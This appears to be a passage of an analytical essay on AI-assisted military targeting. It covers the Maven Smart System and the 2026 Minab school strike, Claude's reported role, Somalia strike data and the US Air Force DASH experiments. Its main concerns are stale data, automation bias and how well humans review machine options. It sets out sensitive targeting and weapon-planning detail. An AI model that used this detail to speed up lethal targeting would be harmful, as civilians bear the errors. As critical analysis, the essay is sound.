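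A longer review would have been a lot of work, but perhaps not impossible. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day could do that in under three weeks, compared with about two hours at 20 seconds a name. The IDF may not have had a hundred trained analysts to spare in October 2023. In that case it could have started with the most important names and left the rest unapproved, since the law does not oblige a force to attack everyone on a list. Wanting more strikes does not by itself make a longer check infeasible. Human Rights Watch takes the same view of deliberately shortened verification in general, and legal scholars have proposed rules to prevent such shortening.

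### Whether faster analysis leaves more time for care

The IDF says its tools improve intelligence and reduce mistakes, and has claimed that the Gospel reduces civilian casualties. Dorsey accepts that such systems can sometimes help protect civilians. Software that gathers photographs, intercepts and building plans in a minute could leave an analyst hours to study them, and could flag a clinic next door that a tired person would have missed.

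Some of the time AI saves has to go on checking the software. Amoroso and colleagues think that in nuclear warning, this checking could use up all the time saved. AI probably saved much more time in Gaza, because gathering intelligence by hand is slow, but RUSI finds that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy.

Suppose an analyst used to spend three hours gathering material on a target and one hour checking it, finishing two targets in an eight-hour shift. If software now gathers the material almost instantly, the analyst could spend the shift checking two targets for four hours each, eight for an hour each, or 1,440 for 20 seconds each.

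## Iran, 2026: the Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One of them was a primary school in the southern town of Minab. US records had listed the site as a military compound for years, and neither the software nor the people who reviewed the target corrected the entry. The men on Lavender's list in Gaza, by contrast, became targets because a program found something suspicious in fresh data.

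The Pentagon has not released its review of the strike. Most of what the public knows about the review comes from Bloomberg's anonymous interviews with officials directly involved in it and with more than two dozen other people. The Los Angeles Times reprinted Bloomberg's investigation as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

### How Maven turns sensor data into a proposed strike

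The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which staff now use the results. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington research institute, draws on official demonstrations and Palantir's own documents. Together with press reports, it gives roughly this sequence:

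1. **Join the feeds.** The platform puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. **Label objects.** Computer-vision models, which recognise things in images, draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts confirm or reject the labels.
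3. **Nominate and rank.** The software suggests targets and helps staff put them in order of priority.
4. **Propose a weapon.** A user selects a target, and the software ranks the available aircraft or other forces by time to strike, distance and fuel.
5. **Order and watch.** The user orders the strike from the same screen and follows its effects on the sensor feeds.

Staff used to do this on eight or nine separate systems and move detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If so, a team that no longer had to collect data could spend about 33 times as long analysing each target, or analyse about 33 times as many targets without spending longer on each.

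An assessment quoted by CSIS suggests that the Army used the gain to do the same work with fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the quoted comparison doesn't include error rates. Replacing 2,000 people with 20 also removes most of the people who might have known something about a particular building.

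Maven has been fairly poor at recognizing objects. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) puts its accuracy at 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. This weakness matters most for new or moving targets. It probably mattered little in Minab, where the compound had been on record for years and could be found without the software.

### What Claude contributed

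Claude, a large language model made by the company Anthropic, has powered Maven's text functions. Such models can answer an analyst's questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and help draft courses of action. Reports disagree about which of these things Claude did in the Iran war:

- It scanned and summarised documents, according to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.
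- It helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026).
- It ranked targets and drafted legal justifications, according to Livingstone.
- It suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

The first three could all be true of different tools on the same platform. The last is doubtful, because 1,000 is also roughly the number of targets that US forces struck that day, and many of those had been on American lists long before Claude existed. If Livingstone is right, legal drafting would be the most worrying use. A legal reviewer would then begin with a fluent case for the strike, which would read just as well if it relied on an outdated database entry. No published evidence shows what, if anything, Claude wrote about the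 Minab site.

Anthropic and the Pentagon were meanwhile disputing the contract. According to CSIS, Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Neither restriction would have prevented the Minab strike, because people approved it.

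### Capacity, nominations and strikes

Public discussion of Maven's speed tends to conflate the number of targets a staff could process, the number nominated, and the number hit.

Estimates of capacity come mainly from Katrina Manson, a journalist and author of *Project Maven*, a history of the programme. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, told her that computer vision had made targeting ten times as fast and that language models had made it another five times as fast. CSIS treats 1,000 targets in a day as ten times what was possible before the Maven platform, which puts the old capacity at about 100. Language models would then raise it from about 1,000 a day to about 5,000. That figure is an estimate of capacity, and nobody has shown that staff ever checked that many targets in a day.

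The number of nominations for the Iran campaign is not public. The New Indian Express's account of the Bloomberg findings says that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, after negotiations with Iran collapsed. Reviewers presumably rejected some nominations, but without knowing how many, it is impossible to tell how selective they were.

The number of strikes is the best-documented figure. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and, according to The Decoder, over 3,000 in the first days. 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying The Atlantic, gives 13,000 for the first weeks. If that period was four to six weeks, the average was about 310 to 460 a day, well below the first day's pace. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and the commander's plans, so the drop does not mean the software slowed down.

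A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 strikes in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. At 5,000 a day it would be one every 17 seconds. These are intervals between events for the force as a whole. They are not the time that anyone spent on a target, because many reviewers work at once and much of the preparation took place before the first day. The average review time is instead

average review time = reviewers × hours each one works ÷ number of targets

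Suppose 20 reviewers had worked 12 hours a day for the three days before the war. They would have had 720 hours for 1,000 targets, or 43 minutes per target. With only one day, they would have had 14 minutes per target, while 100 reviewers with three days would have had 3.6 hours. Neither the Pentagon nor Bloomberg has published the real numbers of people and hours, so the actual average could be within this range or outside it.

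An average review time can also hide large differences between targets. Reviewers might reasonably spend two hours on a building first seen in drone footage days earlier and two minutes on a naval compound known for years. The compound would then get less scrutiny, even though its file is more likely to be out of date.

Manson describes a targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept". This suggests that approval on such a platform can become routine, but one person's clicks don't show how common the habit was. Someone might also click quickly through cases they had already studied. The share of nominations that reviewers reject would be better evidence.

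### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Bloomberg's reporting makes it possible to follow both the building and its record:

- **By 2017.** New walls and entrances separate the school from the base.
- **2018.** A commercial satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.
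- **2019.** A US intelligence analyst notices changes at the site and records them in a system with no connection to the main target database.
- **The years before the war.** Staff review the building several times, according to The Decoder, but nobody updates the database.
- **Late February 2026.** The Trump administration demands an overwhelming opening assault. Staff load the site into Maven as an IRGC facility, and it emerges as one of the recommended targets for the first day.
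- **28 February.** Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds.

The 2019 analyst had noticed the change, but the main database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people entering data by hand. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

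Old photographs seem to have been part of the problem, although they don't fully explain it. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used a seven-year-old image that did not show the school. An image of that age would date from about 2019, after the walls and the football pitch had appeared. Either it was older than reported, or it was too coarse to show them, or nobody recognised what they meant. A newer photograph would have helped in the first two cases, but in the third somebody would also have had to compare it with an older one.

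The target then passed through several human checks. According to Albergotti, reviewers commonly look over targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images for changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this before the Minab strike, or whether Centcom used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the accuracy of the intelligence itself. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable to skip vetting for first-day targets.

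According to The New Indian Express, confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. Adding reviewers does little to catch this sort of error if they all rely on the same record. If five people check a wrong entry using separate evidence, and each has a 50% chance of catching the error, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they only read the classification from the same database, they will miss it every time.

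### The dead and the unreleased report

Counts of the dead range from more than 150 to 180. Bloomberg reports more than 150, at least 123 of them children. In March, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165 civilians and Livingstone at least 168. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports over 170, and Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* gives 175 to 180. The monitoring group Airwars spent months recording the victims by name and age. Its work supports a figure of more than 100 schoolchildren, according to its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*.

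An initial US inquiry found within a week that American forces were probably responsible for the strike, a finding Reuters first reported on 5 March (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon then handed the investigation to a general from outside Centcom. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and that Centcom has held it since, according to CNN reporting carried by Egypt Independent. The military also delayed its standard intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

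Senators tried to block the defence secretary's travel funds until the Pentagon released its report on the school strike (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials meant to wait until after the elections, and that both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force disclosure. On 22 November, after the elections, 72news.ru still described the causes of the strike as undisclosed.

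The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran said in September that there were reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had failed to do "everything feasible to verify" the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The finding that the United States failed to verify the target looks well supported, because commercial satellite images showed the changes and even Iranian business listings included the school, according to Reuters, cited by Albergotti. Whether the failure went beyond negligence is harder to assess without knowing what particular officers knew. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and a senior official told Bloomberg that it does not target civilians.

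### Weighing stale data, haste, staff cuts and trust in Maven

The error would not have happened without the outdated entry. Military experts told Albergotti that the site would have come off the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. But the entry had been wrong for at least six years, so it alone cannot explain why nobody caught the mistake in February. Commands also knew that such data becomes outdated. In Syria in the mid-2010s, according to The Decoder, some of the data was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

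Haste is the explanation closest to overload. The officials told Bloomberg that the order for a huge opening assault left less time to finalise targets. Maven cut the time needed to prepare lists of proposed targets from hours to several minutes, but that figure does not include checking a school. More time would have helped only if people had used it to look for new evidence. Staff had reviewed the building several times in earlier years, when no war was about to start, and had not changed its entry.

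The shortage of time was also partly the government's choice. Planners had a serious reason to strike many places at once, because they wanted to paralyse Iran's forces before those forces could respond. This was a much weaker reason to check all the targets in the final days, since Centcom had compiled its list over decades. Spending ten minutes on a current image of each of 1,000 sites would have taken 167 hours, or two days for about eight people working ten-hour shifts. Centcom could have checked fixed sites this way before anyone chose the date of the attack, leaving only last-minute changes to check at the end.

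The staff cuts removed a check that might have worked differently from the others, because civilian-harm teams map a target's civilian surroundings and start by looking for schools and homes instead of confirming that a compound is military. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team from ten to one. At ten minutes a target, ten people could review 1,000 targets in about 17 hours, while one person would need about 167. No one from Centcom's team reviewed Minab, which the officials attributed both to the cuts and to a separate decision to leave the team out of planning. Restoring the other nine posts would not have helped if planners had still left the team out. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether even a full review would have raised questions about the site.

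According to the same officials, some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or contradictory intelligence. If so, they probably took the absence of a warning to mean that the software had checked the site and found nothing wrong. This is automation bias, and more time alone would not correct it, because a reviewer who believes the software has already checked a record's age has little reason to check it again.

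A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault in Minab. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but said users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contracts say. Palantir may well be right about the contract, but users may still have been unable to tell from the screen that nobody had checked the data.

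Others blame the error on people alone. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused it, and Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compile target lists. Albergotti writes that AI would probably not have made this mistake because it can take in far more information than current human-led systems. That is true only of a program that has the right images and an instruction to compare them. Maven was already in use, and no warning about the school is known to have reached a commander. These accounts also came out six months before officials described overreliance on Maven to Bloomberg. Blaming people does not rule that out, since relying too much on software is itself a human error.

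The evidence most strongly supports the stale entry as a cause, since nothing else could have put the school on the list. After that, the lack of a check against fresh evidence seems to matter more than the minutes available per target. Haste, the cuts and trust in Maven each made such a check less likely, but how much is still unknown. The unreleased report could help answer this if it includes when someone last looked at a current image, and who thought that someone else, or the software, had done so.

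### Rechecking target data by machine

After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target for facts that would disqualify it and for inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from one anonymous source and doesn't include how many real errors the functions found or missed. Some targeting experts propose a similar check against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing anything it flags.

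Such a tool could save a great deal of work. Suppose a database holds 5,000 targets, 25 of them wrong, and the tool flags 20 of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers would have about 269 targets to check. At half an hour each, that would take about 135 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 5,000.

But only about 7% of the flags would mark real errors, so reviewers might get used to dismissing them. The five wrong targets without a flag would be even more dangerous, because people would now have a better reason to trust targets the software hadn't flagged.

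A display could reduce that danger by showing the date of the latest image, the databases the tool searched and any it could not reach. "No conflict found" means little if the newest image is from 2019 and the tool has no access to the system where an analyst left a note. If the Minab target had been labelled "no image newer than seven years", a reviewer could have understood the problem in seconds.

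The tool also needs evidence from outside the target database, for the same reason that five reviewers do. It could have found the 2019 note only if someone had connected the two systems, which is slow administrative work that better AI does not replace. A simpler safeguard is to block any fixed target until a person has checked a recent image to confirm what the site is used for. This would have stopped the Minab strike if the reviewer had recognised the school, and it does not depend on a program detecting a painted wall. In a sudden war, the rule would prevent a force from striking some targets in time. For buildings that have stood for decades, the force can mostly avoid this problem by renewing the images in peacetime.

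### Maven's early use in Somalia

Minab is one strike, and supporters of AI targeting can fairly reply that people bombed the wrong buildings long before Maven. An investigation by Airwars and The Intercept looked at a larger number of strikes, from the programme's first years. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, and its companion article, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, start from Manson's reporting that Maven's computer vision arrived at a base in Somalia in December 2017. The study compares alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts:

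| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52, but most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for some 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19.

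The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153). That rise could be due to chance, since a gap of that size would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. The growth in the total number of strikes is too large to be due to chance.

It is unclear whether Maven caused that growth. Shortly before it arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target of a strike there was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths without new software. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used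 AI, and The Intercept acknowledges that this makes firm conclusions about AI's role nearly impossible.

The study's more modest conclusion, that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, is better supported. But the data are also consistent with Maven making each strike somewhat safer while the looser rules made strikes more dangerous. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Early performance gives reason for doubt. According to Manson, the first models detected objects in unfamiliar terrain less than 30% of the time, and sometimes less than 10%, though her figures are not specific to Somalia.

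Comparison with a country where the rules had loosened but Maven had not arrived would help separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the software. A record of which strikes began with a machine detection would help more, because the software may do most of its harm or good through the targets it adds. Shabibi describes such a case from Syria in 2019. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

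## US Air Force DASH experiments, 2025 and 2026: thousands of machine-made options

The Maven Smart System can suggest a weapon for each target. The US Air Force has been testing software that plans more of the operation, including which supporting forces to send, by which route and when. It calls the experiments the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In one, in July 2025, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour, far more than a crew could read in that time.

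The Advanced Battle Management System team leads the experiments. The system is the Air Force's effort to link its sensors, weapons and commanders. In each experiment, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas with air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation. The developers watch the battle managers work, write a tool for them and revise it as the battle managers use it. The data are unclassified so that companies can join easily. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the team divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each DASH experiment in 2025 dealt with one of them.

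| Experiment | What the software did | Who took part |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Recommended what to do about each unit or object | Four companies, an Air Force coding team, US and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Ranked the weapons or other means for each task | Six companies, an Air Force coding team, US battle managers |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Planned sequences of actions | Six companies, an Air Force coding team, US, Canadian and British personnel |
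| MASH, May 2026 | Did all three of these in a row | Six companies, an Air Force coding team, US Air Force and Space Force personnel |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommended actions against targets and planned sequences | Company and military developers, Air Force battle managers, a crew led by a Space Force officer |

Most public information about the results comes from the Air Force's own articles and from interviews with its officers, who have an interest in the programme's success.

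In DASH 1, the battle managers worked through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. The problems ranged from striking an enemy target to refuelling friendly aircraft, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), an article by an Air Force public affairs writer, reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Since everyone used the software second, some of the gain may have come from practice. Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times as fast, but having half the crews start with the software would have shown how much it contributed.

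### Ten options in eight seconds

The software in DASH 2 performed a task the Air Force calls "match effectors", which an Air Force solicitation on the tender site BidNet Direct defines as ranking the units or weapons that "potentially can and may" achieve a given effect. The software read each order and returned a ranked list, often with reasons. It could propose Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations as well as aircraft. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that doing this by hand is very slow, because a single task may need weapons on two aircraft, a third aircraft to gather intelligence and a data link.

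Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, told reporters that people using traditional methods produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The software therefore produced about 400 times as many options per minute.

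Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, gave smaller ratios. He told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations sixteen times as fast and produced thirty times as many solutions, and that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in one hour. The thirtyfold ratio is hard to reconcile with the 6,000 solutions. The human rate of three options in 16 minutes is about 11 an hour, and thirty times that is about 340. Either those two tools were far from typical, or they counted small variations on a plan as separate solutions.

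Claude also said that the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software's accuracy was on par with human performance. Both statements can be true, because people make mistakes too. One company's recommendations were about 70% valid, and Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this to more than 90%. Software that is as accurate as people can still give a reviewer hundreds of times as many errors to find, because it generates far more options. At 70% validity, 1,800 of 6,000 machine-made options would be bad. People with the same error rate would produce three or four bad options in an hour, out of 11.

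### An infrared weapon under cloud

Claude said the errors were subtle, and gave the example of software that proposes an infrared weapon in cloudy weather. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* has his fullest description. An infrared seeker guides a weapon by the heat its target gives off. Water droplets in cloud absorb and scatter this radiation, so the seeker may not detect the target until the weapon has dropped below the cloud, with little time left to correct its course. If the cloud is low and thick, the seeker may not detect the target at all.

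Such a plan can be right in every other respect, with the aircraft in range, a powerful enough warhead and a weapon that arrives on time. To see the problem, a reviewer has to know the weapon's seeker type and the weather over the target at the time of the strike, and connect the two. This makes the plan much harder to reject than one that sends tanks on an air mission.

Errors like this probably also affect many options at once. Software that ignores cloud will make the same mistake in every option that uses an infrared weapon against a target under cloud, and it won't rank those options lower. If the infrared weapon is otherwise the best choice, the top ten options could all fail for the same reason. But one new rule would remove all the faulty options. This would fit Ohlund's remark about a single fix, although he did not say what the fix was.

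Claude blamed the developers' two-week deadline for writing the software and expected later versions to account for such factors. That is plausible for cloud, which is now a known problem. But developers can only write rules for factors they have thought of, and a battle manager may be the first to notice a new one.

### What it costs to check 6,000 options

If a reviewer spent ten seconds on each option, checking the 6,000 options that one tool made in an hour would take 16.7 hours. By the measure used earlier for target nominations, a single reviewer's load would be 16.7. Seventeen people working without a pause could just keep up, and keeping each reviewer below 70% busy would take 24 people. Ten seconds is hardly enough to look up a seeker and a weather forecast. At one minute per option, the list would take 100 hours.

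With 20 problems in an hour, a reviewer has three minutes per problem to consider about 300 options. At ten seconds per option, the reviewer can look at 18 of them.

Claude's smaller batch of ten options is much easier to handle. At one minute each, the options take ten minutes to check, so the software and the reviewer together still finish sooner than the people who needed 16 minutes to write three plans. They would be slower only if each check took more than about 95 seconds. The comparison also slightly favors the people, because it leaves out the time somebody should spend checking their plans.

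A battle manager who needs only one workable plan does not need to read all 300. If 70% of the options are valid and the bad ones are scattered at random, the manager will have to read 1.4 options on average to find a valid one. But errors like the infrared one are not scattered at random, so all the options at the top of the list may be bad. The first workable plan also may not be the one that puts the fewest civilians or aircrew at risk.

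The force can therefore filter the options or group them before a person sees them. A filter removes every option that breaks a written rule, such as "no infrared weapon through thick cloud". It takes none of the reviewer's time, but it misses any fault that nobody has written a rule for. Grouping lets the reviewer judge similar options together. If the 300 options for a problem use only 12 combinations of aircraft and weapon, a reviewer can spend ten seconds on each combination and finish in two minutes. Rejecting the infrared combinations removes every option that uses them. Options within a group may still differ in important ways, for example if one route crosses a town, so the reviewer has to look more closely at the group they choose. DASH 2 did not establish how many options a person should see, though other experiments have tried to measure this.

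Grouping is also less useful when the reviewer doesn't know the equipment. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that if he needed sensors on something, he would automatically think of a reconnaissance aircraft, when a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. A longer list helps by including options a battle manager would never have thought of, but these are often the ones they are least able to check. Mucheberger added that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems.

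### DASH 3 and the 97% result

DASH 3 required complete plans that accounted for fuel, timing, routes, risk and supporting forces. Some problems were standard, such as planning an airstrike or finding new bases for aircraft whose home airfield had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship.

The results look like a large improvement on DASH 2. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the software could generate such plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's solutions were viable and tactically valid. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options met that standard.

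Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and pressed the operators to decide quickly. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. A real headquarters would normally have someone who knew the subject, so a full staff could probably do better than 48%.

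People and software received the same briefing, about 20 pages of guidance and tables of weapon performance. The people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. But the company with the best tool had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97% therefore reflects both the software and a good deal of human preparation. A force could do some of this preparation before a war, but preparing a report that arrives mid-battle would be harder.

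The comparison also sets the best tool against typical human performance. Suppose seven tools were equally good, each with an 85% chance of producing a viable plan, and graders scored 30 plans from each. By luck alone, the top score would average about 93%. Such luck can't explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but the best tool's score is a poor guide to what a force would get from an average one. Henley's article has no scores for the other six tools.

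Weather was largely missing from DASH 3. The simulation could not fully include it, so the organisers announced some effects themselves, such as a closed airfield or a delay. The best-known error in DASH 2 involved cloud, and a tool that still ignored cloud could have scored just as well in DASH 3, so the 97% does not show that developers had fixed that error.

Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant outputs. That is encouraging, but the term does not cover errors such as proposing an infrared weapon for a cloudy day, where the weapon and the target both exist but the software has left out a fact that makes the plan fail. Ohlund also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in producing a plan that a force can carry out.

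It is also unclear what graders counted as viable. If they checked only that a plan would work with the fuel, weapons and time available, a plan could pass and still cause excessive civilian harm. The Air Force's solicitation defines "match effectors" to include what a force is permitted to do as well as what it can do, and DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the things a battle manager considers. But Ohlund's phrase, "viability and tactical validity", does not show whether graders considered that risk.

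### Three tools in a row: MASH, May 2026

The Air Force's next experiment, the Multi-Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (MASH), combined the three earlier tasks. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how one tool recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the means of carrying out each recommendation, and a third added whatever else each match needed. The tools in a single run came from different companies, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

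A chain like this multiplies options. If the first tool suggests five actions, the second finds ten ways to do each, and the third plans each of those in four versions, they produce 200 plans (5 × 10 × 4). Errors can also accumulate along the chain. If each tool is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 91% of the time. At 90% each, that falls to 73%. A person who sees only the finished plan may also struggle to tell which tool made the mistake.

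Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, gave the most specific result. He said that his team had taken 50 minutes to an hour to complete one task a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in that time. He also called the options accurate. This is one participant's account, and his team had gained a week of practice in between. The team's speed also doesn't show how thoroughly it checked the options. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the analysis was still under way, but that the first trends resembled the earlier results.

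Ohlund pointed out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation, and prepares options for a general who does. He wants the computers to consider every possible effect so that staff can present "the highest quality menu of decisions" to the right commander. This division of labour is sensible because a general should not have to read 200 plans, but the general then depends on the battle manager to have caught the problem with the infrared weapon, and may have no reason to ask about the cloud.

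### The July 2026 sprint and problems with "no perfect answer"

The Air Force used the DASH name again for a sprint in July 2026. A copy of its solicitation on FedOps (2026) lists tentative dates of 13 to 23 July. According to Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, a member of the Space Force led the crew this time, and the rules of engagement changed during the scenario.

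A rule change is a good test of how crews and tools handle a long list of options, because it makes some of the options impermissible. Software can recheck thousands of options in moments if someone has entered the new rule correctly, but a person halfway through the list has to remember which of the options they have already accepted now break the rule. Henley's article does not report how either the crews or the tools coped.

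Elizabeth Frost, who led the sprint for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* that good software, well matched to its users, can leave operators with more attention to spare. The Air Force released that article on 8 September, according to Edwards (2026). Specialists were analysing data on operators' workload on 22 July, according to a photo caption in Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, but the September article has no workload figures to support Frost's claim.

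Even a measured drop in workload could be hard to interpret. An operator has less to do if the software takes over the tedious work of looking up fuel and distances, or if they stop checking its results. A workload score alone can't distinguish between the two, and only the first leaves the operator with more attention for judging the plan.

Ohlund said that the experiments were moving on to ambiguous problems in which people must weigh trade-offs and decide "when there is no perfect answer". An example might be a strike that works only if a tanker aircraft flies within range of enemy missiles. One commander might accept the risk to the tanker's crew and another might wait a day, and neither would have made a planning error. The percentage of viable plans says little about performance on such a problem, because both choices are viable. It would be more useful to know whether the commander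 understood what each choice risked. (Such a problem still has acceptable answers, unlike an infeasible one.)

### Whether people catch the bad options

After DASH 2, Claude told reporters that a human would have to stay involved "for the foreseeable future" to make sure the options were viable. Whether this safeguard works depends on how many bad options people reject. The Air Force's articles give no figure for this, although they report how fast the software was, how much it produced and how often its output was valid. The Air Force may already have some of the evidence, because the Department of War says its researchers collected data on operator performance, workload and teamwork during DASH 2.

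DASH 3 offers some indirect evidence that operators may miss flaws in machine-made plans. More than half of the plans that people wrote under pressure were not viable, and someone who forgets a fuel limit while writing a plan may also miss it while reading one. Reading is probably easier, though, especially if the display shows the fuel limit next to the route. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, described some of the software's outputs as about "80% solutions", so operators did notice flaws, but they could not report the ones they missed.

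Nguyen also said that her trust in the system grew during the experiment. That is good if the tool deserves it, but when a tool is right 97% of the time, only about one option in 33 is bad. The long runs of good options give reviewers little reason to keep checking, as they did for the Patriot crews. More accurate software can therefore make the remaining errors harder to catch.

In an invented comparison, one tool produces 97 viable options in every 100, but the crew has come to trust it and catches only one in five of the bad ones, so 2.4 bad options get through on average. A second tool produces only 90 viable options in every 100, but it shows its assumptions clearly, so the crew catches nine in ten of the bad ones and one gets through on average. The second tool gives the safer result despite being less accurate, but the first tool would win a contest that scored only the software's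 output.

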